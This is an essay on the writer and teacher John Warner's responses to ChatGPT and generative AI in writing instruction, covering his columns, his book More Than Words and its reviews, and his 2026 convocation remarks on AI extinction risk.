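OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Warner soon responded with a Twitter thread, a column and a newsletter essay. He was amazed by the program but less alarmed than many teachers. In *Stressing pedagogical principles over AI promises*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, he recalled seeing software that could get a B on a high school literature essay in seconds and thinking, "Let's stop doing that now."

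For the Inside Higher Ed column, Warner gave ChatGPT questions from past Advanced Placement exams in literature, history and political science, which high school students take for college credit. He reported that it "crushed them." One literature question gave students forty minutes to write an essay on a work of fiction in which a house is an important symbol. ChatGPT wrote one on Charlotte Perkins Gilman's "The Yellow Wallpaper" in about twelve seconds, and Warner was certain that it would score a 5.

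No exam reader graded these answers, so the top marks are Warner's prediction. Five is the highest score for the whole exam, and readers use a separate scale for each essay. Warner also admitted that he often did not know enough to check the facts. He did not think this would affect the score, because he believed that these graders, like those of other standardized tests, ignore whether the content is true. He was an experienced judge of student prose, and his prediction was plausible, but he gave too little support for his claim about the graders.

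In the newsletter essay, Warner tried fiction, the subject GPT-3 had failed. He asked for a story set in the 1970s about an eighth-grade girl thinking about a boy named Billy. After about a minute he had something "perfectly okay," like the work of a student in an introductory class. The opening sentence was odd, the song in the story did not suit the situation, and the descriptions were sterile. He suggested cutting every line that only repeated his prompt, so that the reader would have to infer those facts. Then he asked for more sense of place, which helped, but the prose still had no voice. Finally he asked for the style of Molly Ivins, the political columnist. The result did not sound like Ivins, but it was livelier. The girl, who had been sitting on her bed staring at the ceiling, was now "holed up" and looking for the meaning of life, "or at least the meaning of Billy," a phrase Warner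 called "downright good."

Warner took the trial as evidence that good results depended on the person giving instructions. He could improve the story because he knew what was wrong with it, whereas a student avoiding the work would probably hand in the first version. That was a reasonable reading in 2022, but he had supplied only the diagnosis and a columnist's name. The program produced the phrase he admired, which is hard to reconcile with the same essay, where he described it as a "bullshitter" that arranged word patterns without any appreciation of meaning.

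Warner mainly argued that if a program that "literally understands nothing about content" can earn top marks on a school assignment, the assignment is at fault because it does not measure understanding. He cited Campbell's law, the principle that when people work toward a measure, they corrupt the process it is supposed to measure. In his view, schools had rewarded students for behaving like algorithms, which an algorithm could now do faster.

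The argument is stronger against using the essay as a test than against using it as an exercise, since children still learn something from doing sums even though a calculator can do them without understanding arithmetic. To show that students gain little from writing such essays, Warner has to rely on his earlier case against the five-paragraph essay and the habits it teaches. Derek Bruff, in *Generative AI and writing*, recalled Warner as an "essential voice" in those months and took from the newsletter the idea that essays ChatGPT could write well might not be worth writing. If that were a general rule, the list of worthwhile assignments would shrink with every new model. But when Warner tested assignments from *The Writer's Practice*, he kept the ones ChatGPT could handle, because he graded more than the finished text.

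Warner therefore recommended that teachers use process grading and give students work that interests them and has some value outside the class. He also wanted teachers to stop giving a C-plus or a B to fluent but empty prose. In the Twitter thread, copied on Upcarta, he urged them to stop rewarding "what the algorithm can do." He said they should require synthesis and a student's own perspective. He was also open to assignments that used AI, and mentioned the novelist Chandler Klang Smith, who was writing fiction with a program called Sudowrite. He added that none of this would work unless teachers had enough time.

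The advice to require synthesis has held up least well, because it depended on the software being bad at synthesis. Collecting drafts and reflections offers less protection than it did, since students can now ask a model for those too. Warner's one-on-one conversations with students are much harder to fake, but they are the first thing teachers drop when classes are too large.

### What later systems changed

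Warner told Inside Higher Ed readers in December 2022 that ChatGPT was "not capable of synthesis or intuitive leaps." He was describing the program as it existed then, and he wrote in the newsletter that he had little confidence teachers could stay ahead of it. But he soon extended the claim to large language models in general. He wrote in June 2023 that they "cannot think," and a year later he told Teaching in Higher Ed that the technology "does not reason."

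As claims about ability, these have not held up. In 2023 a Harvard student asked seven of the university's professors and teaching assistants to grade essays by GPT-4, the next major model after GPT-3. Slow Boring's *ChatGPT goes to Harvard* reports three A's, an A-minus, a B, a B-minus and a pass, for an average of 3.57. GPT-3's best grade two years earlier had been a B-minus.

A mathematical result has to be correct, whereas essay grades might only show, as Warner would say, that professors reward fluent prose. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported a result involving AI in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had just posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect a whole network with the lowest total weight. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion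 to the size of the network. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The AI's contribution was synthesis by any ordinary standard, and very probably an intuitive leap too.

Warner could still say that the model did not think, if he means that thinking requires feelings or intentions. But a teacher can no longer use the word in that sense to predict what the software will fail to do, and so cannot design an assignment around it.

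Warner also argues that writing benefits the writer, a claim that better software does not refute. In the newsletter essay, he compared writing to a vigorous hike. Writing puts him in touch with his mind as hiking does with his body, and he fully understands what he thinks only by writing it down. People still hike even though cars are faster. He had hidden the same idea near the end of *The Funny Man*, where the narrator says that the best stories "are those we tell ourselves." Warner wrote the line before he knew whether anyone would publish the book, as a private reminder of how interesting the novel had been to work out.

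Warner was more precise about what is lost when a model does the writing on Teaching in Higher Ed, where the host, Bonni Stachowiak, said she used a language model for formal letters of recommendation. He granted that this could work for highly structured writing with a definite purpose and facts the writer already knows. He preferred letters that were "quirky and spiky," but his main point was about how writing a letter affects the writer. He has to reread the student's work and his own comments, and remember what he was teaching and why. Sometimes he realizes that he would never give that assignment again. He would miss this even if a model produced an equally good letter. He left it to each person to decide whether the benefit was worth the time.

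This argument depends on what happens to people when they write, not on what machines can produce. Warner's evidence is mostly his own experience as someone who has written for pleasure all his adult life, whereas most of his first-year students said they would have taken an A for learning nothing. He would answer that school had never given them the experience he was describing. That may well be true, but someone still has to show that better assignments would give it to them.

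### Software companies, Arizona State and the dead

The December pieces drew the attention of companies developing writing software, and Warner talked to five or six of them. He told one friendly founder that he hoped the product would fail, because schools would like it and it would make their problems worse. He made an exception for Frankenstories, an Australian game. Players have two minutes to respond to a picture and an instruction, for example to write about a basket of kittens as mortal enemies. They then vote for the best entry, which becomes the start of a story that everyone continues. Warner liked it because students from third grade up wrote without worrying about being graded. He did some work for the company and acquired what he called a "vanishingly small portion" of it.

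In early 2024, Arizona State University agreed with OpenAI to give approved students free access to ChatGPT. Warner compared the news to the Death Star firing on the souls of thousands of first-year writing instructors. He argued that ChatGPT could not teach writing because it had "no genuine intent at meaning or communication" behind its sentences. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, thought the question was still open, since in his experience ChatGPT wrote quite well. He also asked why colleges needed thousands of first-year writing instructors when their students had already finished high school.

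Warner has a good answer to the question about instructors. *Why They Can't Write* is about students who need the course because high school taught them to follow a template. Downes could reasonably reply that the country should then fix the high schools, which Warner also wants.

The two men are talking about different things when they discuss ChatGPT's writing. Warner could accept that it writes well and still say that nobody means anything by the result. But he has to explain why a teacher needs to mean something, since chess players learn a great deal from programs that have no intentions. His best reply is that a chess move is good or bad whoever is watching, whereas a sentence succeeds or fails with a reader, so student writers need to find out what a real reader made of their work. This supports keeping human readers in the course, but it does not show that students can learn nothing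 about writing from ChatGPT.

By 2024 some teachers were also using chatbots that imitated historical figures, which Warner called "digital necromancy." He told Teaching in Higher Ed that students were not having a conversation with these programs, because they asked questions and got answers that could have come from a textbook. He expected the enthusiasm to fade. He also worried that students would treat a program's predictions as the beliefs of Harriet Tubman or George Washington. He called another problem the Bill and Ted effect, after the film in which two teenagers bring Socrates and Joan of Arc to modern California. Jefferson, for example, would have had thoughts about same-sex marriage if someone had explained it to him. The makers of a Jefferson chatbot can either invent those thoughts or forbid the subject, and forbidding it silences the man they claim to have revived.

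Better models can fix the stilted conversation, but they make the problem of authority worse, because a more convincing imitation of Tubman is easier to believe even though the surviving evidence of what she thought has not changed.

Warner also found it morally troubling to turn real people into an algorithm. He stated this objection too broadly, since novelists and actors have always put words in the mouths of the dead. He had done the same to a living president in *My First Presidentiary*, and on the same podcast he fondly remembered writing historical fiction in Mrs. Minch's fifth-grade class. A child who writes as George Washington has to learn about him and decide what he would say, while a child using a chatbot only has to ask it questions.

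## The book More Than Words and his work since 2025

Basic Books published *More Than Words: How to Think About Writing in the Age of AI* on February 4, 2025. It grew out of Warner's December 2022 newsletter essay. Near the beginning, he writes that he believes "deep down" that ChatGPT by itself cannot kill anything worth preserving, restating the essay's title. In a passage Christman quotes, he adds that people may still lose valuable things through convenience or carelessness, or keep them only for a select few. A revised paperback followed on October 27, 2026. Hachette Book Group's *More Than Words* (2026) lists it at 352 pages, 32 more than the hardcover, and describes the new material as practical resources for teachers and students.

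### Writing as thinking and feeling

The day after publication, Warner read out the main steps of his argument on the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast, in the episode *How to Think About Writing in the Age of AI*. He says writing is thinking because a writer sets out to express an idea and ends up exploring it, and the idea changes as the writer tries to get it onto the page. He believes nearly everyone has realized something while writing, and he used to give students an assignment whose only goal was to have that experience. They recorded the moment when it happened, and the class discussed it afterwards.

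Writing is also feeling, because writers draw on their own experiences. Warner's father died of cancer the fall Warner started at Clemson. A day or two after the memorial, Warner was back in front of a class, explaining the work and apparently feeling nothing. Five years later, he cried harder while writing a small plot twist in *The Funny Man* than he had when his father died, though he had not set out to grieve.

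Warner says that a large language model only generates syntax, because it has no experiences to draw on and nothing it wants to tell anyone. He follows the linguist Emily Bender in calling the process automation instead of intelligence. He also told the podcast that these models can't do math or count the r's in "strawberry." Those examples dated quickly, and by November 2026 an AI had supplied the main ideas for the new minimum spanning tree algorithm.

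Warner's distinction does not depend on the examples. If writing means a person working out what they think and feel, a model cannot write, however good its sentences are. But that conclusion follows from the definition, so it doesn't settle whether the sentences are any good or whether a reader loses anything by reading them. Warner still has to show that people lose something when they let a program produce their text.

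He makes that case partly through Tang, the powdered orange drink that advertisers promoted in his childhood as the drink of astronauts. Warner and his brother begged for it although the family refrigerator was full of fresh juice. He doesn't want to abolish Tang, which is useful on a rocket, but he fears that people who drink nothing else will think it is orange juice, and that people surrounded by generated text will likewise forget what writing was. The comparison works better for writers than for readers, because someone who has a program write a page misses the thinking even if the page is good. A reader may not be able to tell that a program produced a good page, whereas anyone who knows orange juice can taste that Tang is worse.

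His most telling example is a message of condolence that staff at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to compose after the 2023 mass shooting at Michigan State University. According to Publishers Weekly's *More Than Words* (2024), an early review, Warner suggests that this let them address the tragedy without having to grapple with it. People who write such a message themselves have to think about the victims and decide what they can honestly say to frightened students. ChatGPT supplied suitable sentences, so the staff could skip both. The readers lost something too, because condolences matter mostly as a sign that somebody has stopped to think about the bereaved.

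Universities issued hollow statements long before ChatGPT, and an administrator could have adapted the previous one instead. Warner would probably agree, since he made the same complaint about essays that students wrote by template. The Vanderbilt case is good evidence of what people can avoid by using a model, but it doesn't show as clearly that they would have done any better without one.

Warner extends the argument to reading, saying that outsourcing it to AI is "essentially a choice to give up on being human." He had come close to doing this himself without AI. Around 2004 or 2005, he had thirty or forty keyboard shortcuts in Microsoft Word that inserted ready-made comments in the margins of student papers. He realized that he was no longer reading the papers, only skimming them for the mistakes he expected. He loved reading and teaching but loathed working this way, and he resolved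 to respond like a person who had read the work.

Warner also has objections to AI that do not depend on any theory of writing. In a phrase quoted in Christianity Today's *ChatGPT Can String Words Together. Only Humans Can Write* (2025), he calls generative AI "born in sin" because companies train it on copyrighted work and run it on enormous amounts of power and water. He also objects to how the companies treat the workers who screen violent material for them.

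### Resist, renew, explore

Warner titled the last three chapters of *More Than Words* "Resist," "Renew" and "Explore." He wants people to resist talking about language models as if they were human, and to find out what a product is good for before adopting it. Renewal, for him, means returning to human connections and to writing as the work of a "unique intelligence," his term for the mind each person develops through their own experiences. Exploring means finding out where the technology helps people flourish and where it hinders them. He considers this a public matter and calls for debate and regulation, especially for schools.

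Some of the advice in *More Than Words* came from Warner's drumming. While writing the book, he was relearning the drums at a music school that mostly teaches children, after nearly twenty-five years away from the instrument. He noticed that he improved by playing many different songs and enjoying them, and he wants student writers to practice that way instead of writing one five-paragraph essay after another.

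He admits that the scheme is hard to follow. In a comment quoted by Bruff, he wrote that people are trying to resist, renew and explore at the same time, while the software spreads and changes too fast for anyone to stop and orient themselves.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly liked the book, though some were already sympathetic to it before reading. Lin Johnson, a writer and editor who reviewed it for Christianity Today, was already unimpressed by AI prose and said she had been prepared to like the book. She praised Warner for enlivening a technical subject with personal stories and real ChatGPT responses. The environmental argument was new to her, and she finished the book more convinced of the need for regulation.

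Christman felt vindicated as a writing teacher. He thought Warner's memories made the best case for good teaching, such as his memory of a graduate-school mentor who phoned Warner at home to explain gently that he had misused "penultimate" in class. But the more examples Christman read, the more anxious he became about what colleges might throw away. He feared that the people who most needed the book had a professional interest in not understanding it. Christman bans ChatGPT from his own course except for copyediting, a stricter policy than anything Warner asks for.

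Publishers Weekly praised Warner's commentary on how AI lets people bypass critical thinking, but called his suggestions "thought-provoking if broad." His advice that teachers devise more reflective assignments is broad, and the resources in the revised paperback are meant to address that. Kirkus Reviews (2024) called the book an "impassioned plea" and recommended it to humanists, but suspected that his effort might be futile, a doubt about his chances of success rather than his argument.

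Hachette Book Group, the publisher of *More Than Words*, quotes one word from Joseph Epstein's review in The Wall Street Journal, "Compelling," without his reasons. It also quotes David Perry of The Washington Post, who credits Warner with showing that writing is a human process connecting thought, memory, intention and language rather than a matter of producing words. Dave Eggers, who hired Warner at McSweeney's, calls the book essential.

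The harshest review came from Seng (2025), a researcher in technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Book review*, she objected that Warner uses "AI," "generative AI" and "large language model" interchangeably and has a very idealistic concept of writing. She pointed out that how much a writer feels depends on the kind of text. She also wanted more evidence, including what Warner's students thought, and some philosophical account of why writing is distinctively human.

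Her point about kinds of text is good, because Warner's definition fits essays and novels far better than the minutes of a meeting, which people can write without feeling much. She is less persuasive when she asks why he doesn't treat AI tools as extensions of existing ones and cites a survey in which 88.3 percent of nearly 4,000 students in Germany used AI to generate German text. Warner knows that students use the tools but doubts that they learn much by doing so, and the survey figure doesn't show whether they do.

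### Can AI prompt a writer's thinking?

Bruff agreed with Warner that nobody should hand their writing over to a program. He complained that Warner wrote little about the approaches between doing that and avoiding AI altogether, which Bruff saw many careful teachers taking. He asked whether AI could stimulate a writer's thinking as well as replace it.

He gave the example of an assignment by Pary Fassihi, whose students write a draft and then ask ChatGPT specific questions about it, such as whether their evidence is relevant and sufficient. She tells them to stay skeptical and not to make every change it recommends. After revising, they write a reflection on which advice they used. A student who does this honestly has more decisions to make about the essay than one who just hands in the draft.

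In the book, Warner opposes AI feedback even on reasonable terms. He cites a 2024 study by Steiss and colleagues, which Bruff reads as some evidence that chatbots can match human feedback when given clear criteria. Warner dismisses the study because its essay assignments were "lousy, canned prompts." That criticism may be fair, but it does not explain away the quality of the comments. Warner also fears that AI feedback would establish an official taste, which students would learn to satisfy before developing their own. Fassihi's instructions are meant to prevent this, although students anxious about grades may obey the program anyway.

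In late March 2025, Warner (2025) gave a better reason in *AI Can't Do Student Peer Review*, arguing that students who exchange drafts benefit mainly from giving feedback, not from getting it. Because the students are all working on nearly the same writing problem, a student who studies a classmate's attempt also reconsiders their own, and the two then talk about what they tried. Students who send their drafts to ChatGPT instead never have to read anyone else's. This is a strong argument against replacing classmates with software, but Fassihi could have her students exchange drafts and also use ChatGPT.

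Warner came closest to answering Bruff's question in a May 2026 newsletter essay, *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing* (Warner, 2026). He rejected using AI for first drafts or brainstorming because he thought both uses turn writing into something else. He was replying to Ethan Mollick, a prominent writer on working with AI, who had complained about the flood of generated prose but still thought AI could be a fantastic tool for good writers. Mollick has AI play different readers of his work to see whether he has missed something. Warner called this "kind of bullshitty." He argued that imagining an audience is one of a writer's central skills, and that writers should keep honing it themselves, as they did before chatbots.

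So his answer to Bruff's question is close to a flat no, at least for writing. He had some support from a recent New York Times op-ed by Rebecca Winthrop, which described two studies of student writing. By Warner's account, both found that AI assistance narrowed the range of ideas and made students less creative. That is a real concern about brainstorming with AI, but it is less relevant to Mollick, who consults the program about text he has already written. A tool can also be useful even if writers once did without it. Writers once did without copy editors too, and Warner is glad to have the ones who fix his mistakes at the Tribune and Inside Higher Ed.

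### A skeptic, not a refuser

Warner's position is less absolute than that essay suggests. In the column on peer review, he wrote that he was "not a generative AI refuser" but "a skeptic and (perhaps) resister." Before judging a use of AI, he asks what is important about the human activity it would replace. In the May essay, he granted that automated text generation has "some real utility in the world," as long as people don't call it writing. He tells students to separate tasks where "good enough" will do from tasks they benefit from doing themselves, according to *John Warner on Why Writing is (Still) Thinking*, a November 2026 episode of the University of Notre Dame podcast Designed for Learning.

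Warner has also used ChatGPT for his own work. For *More Than Words*, he had it write a sample of his Tribune column to show readers how it differed from his own writing. He also asked it to outline a book he had read several years earlier, and used the outline to find the parts he needed to reread. Bruff considered this the book's only memorable example of the exploring that Warner recommends.

It is a little at odds with *Let's Try to Not Become Huge Dopes*, a newsletter from August 2026. In it, Warner (2026) criticized Nicholas Johnston, the publisher of Axios, who had described using AI to follow the plots, characters and old-fashioned prose of the novels on his summer list, including *The Last of the Mohicans*. Warner called him a dope who was deliberately eroding his ability to read. The cases differ, since Warner had already read his own book and was looking for something in it, while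 Johnston was reading a novel for the first time. But Bruff also mentions a student who listened to an AI summary of a difficult journal article and then read the whole article. Like Johnston, she was getting help with a first reading, and it seems to have made her read more.

### Columns on professors, a provost and publishers

Warner has applied the same test to several professions. He rejects AI as a referee for scholarly journals because a model is "in no sense a peer." He knew of experiments in which models and human reviewers had reached similar results, and responded, "who cares?" He thinks a publication that uses AI this way should disclose it and stop claiming to practice peer review. His demand for disclosure is sound, but his dismissal of the experiments is harder to defend, because researchers rely on referees to catch errors, and those errors matter whether a person or a model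 finds them.

In September 2026 Warner discussed Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. Student journalists had run Schnell's articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI produced a text. Schnell told them by email that he used AI for copyediting, clarity and organization, and took responsibility for the result. Pangram rated that email 100 percent AI-written. Schnell then explained that he had written a draft and accepted several of the AI's suggestions. One Dartmouth senior called for Schnell's dismissal, noting that he had used AI on a Washington Post op-ed about students who cheat with AI.

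Warner (2026), in *AI for Me, but Not for Thee*, concluded that Schnell "didn't write that text." In Warner's view, Schnell had at best replaced writing with AI-assisted text generation, and the Pangram scores suggested that he might have automated it completely. But Warner acknowledged that small changes can move a Pangram score from one extreme to the other, so the scores are weak evidence of complete automation. Even a perfect detector might not settle the question, because a program that rewords every sentence of a careful draft could leave much the same traces as one that wrote the text from scratch. If Schnell's account is true, he did a good deal of thinking before the AI was involved, and Warner's verdict depends on his view that finding the words is part of the thinking. The complaint about a double standard does not depend on that view, because a student who did the same without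 disclosing it would be in trouble.

A month later, Warner (2026) wrote about AI in book publishing in *How Publishers Should Make Use of AI*. Wired had reported, from interviews with more than two dozen workers, that large publishers were using AI to write publicity copy, design covers and email literary agents. Warner predicted that employees would lose both the skill to do this work and any sense of connection to it. He also saw a practical flaw in using AI for publicity, since publicists already send more than reviewers can read. In one working week, publishers had sent him about 56 emails promoting around seventy books, roughly the number he covers in a year. He copes by deleting these emails in batches, and would delete more if AI helped publicists send more.

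Warner proposed that an organization facing AI should consider changing or eliminating a task before automating it. He could imagine using an AI agent to sort publishers' emails by how likely they were to interest him, since he constantly gets pitches for romantasy novels and has never read one. The agent would do some of his reading for him, and in *More Than Words* he had described handing over one's reading to AI as a surrender of one's humanity. But he already deletes many of these emails unread, so the agent might assess a publicist's pitch more fairly than he does.

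### Speaker, columnist and adviser

Warner still writes his weekly Tribune column, his newsletter and "Just Visiting," and he speaks and leads workshops at schools and colleges. The Red Brick Agency represents him as a speaker. In *What (if Anything) Do We Value About Teaching Writing?*, published on November 13, Warner (2026) looked back on well over a hundred talks, workshops and interviews in nearly four years. He wrote that he had met students, teachers, parents and school boards, but not enough administrators and "exactly zero elected officials."

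Warner reported significant progress, especially where students, teachers and administrators worked on the problem together. High schools worried him more, because teachers there often told him they would love to use his methods but couldn't under school accountability systems. A 2025 New York magazine article on college cheating did not quote him, although he recalled talking with the reporter for ninety minutes. He guessed it was because he began every answer with "It's complicated." By the fall of 2026, when Princeton announced free ChatGPT subscriptions for everyone, students were writing to the campus paper to object that they wanted to learn.

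Warner took this as a sign of change. However, students who write to a newspaper are not representative of the student body, and the schools that invite him are presumably among those already thinking about the problem. He also concluded, more modestly, that colleges' arguments about whether to buy ChatGPT or where to put it in a course go nowhere because the colleges haven't first agreed on what they value in learning to write.

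He is also a strategic adviser to Frankenstories, the multiplayer writing game in which he acquired a very small stake. Its Australian maker, Writelike, offers ready-made prompts based on *The Writer's Practice*, according to its *About John Warner and The Writer's Practice*. The company announced *More Than Words* to its customers in February 2025, and in its news headlines it has called the game its "most anti-AI product," one that won an AI grant. Warner therefore has a commercial interest in schools choosing human writing exercises over automated ones, and his speaking business gives him a similar interest. Both give him a reason not to change his views, but neither can explain where those views came from, since he was attacking automated grading in 2013.

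### Extinction risk and the lettuce

On September 18, 2026, Warner gave the convocation address at the University of Maine at Augusta. In *Resist, Renew, Explore*, Warner (2026) began by telling the audience that leaders of the top AI companies believed their technology might kill everyone, and that some put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. He compared this with that summer's outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes severe diarrhea. Investigators had linked the outbreak to lettuce, and Warner gave up lettuce for a month, even though a food safety expert had said that someone who ate a contaminated product had less than a 1 percent chance of serious illness.

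Warner found it odd that executives who believed AI could cause human extinction kept working on it. He asked whether they were sociopaths, or whether the warnings were "some kind of bizarre marketing scheme" to advertise the power of their products. He also thought it plausible that people were simply more afraid of diarrhea than of extinction.

The joke makes a serious point about consistency, since people change their behavior over much smaller risks. But skipping lettuce was easy for Warner and eliminated his own risk from it. A company that stops developing AI gives up a fortune, and the danger remains because its competitors can carry on. An executive could sincerely believe in the risk and still continue, whether or not that is defensible. It is also reasonable to suspect that the warnings are marketing, but they could still be true.

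Warner did not estimate the risk or say how anyone might. He then rejected what he called a larger public narrative, that humanity should step aside for a superior intelligence. He said that AI has general intelligence, but that everyone in the room was *uniquely* intelligent. To demonstrate, he said "cinnamon rolls" and invited his listeners to notice where their memories took them. Each listener remembered a different time and place, including the sizable minority who thought of a Cinnabon. He argued that AI can't do this because it cannot experience anything.

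That is a reply to people who think AI makes human beings pointless, but it does not address the danger he opened with, because a system could do great harm without memories of cinnamon rolls. In February 2025 he had told Teaching in Higher Ed that a machine able to do everything better than people was unlikely, and that even if one arrived, "we still have to live." He meant that people would still need their own minds and each other, whereas the executives were warning that people might not survive.
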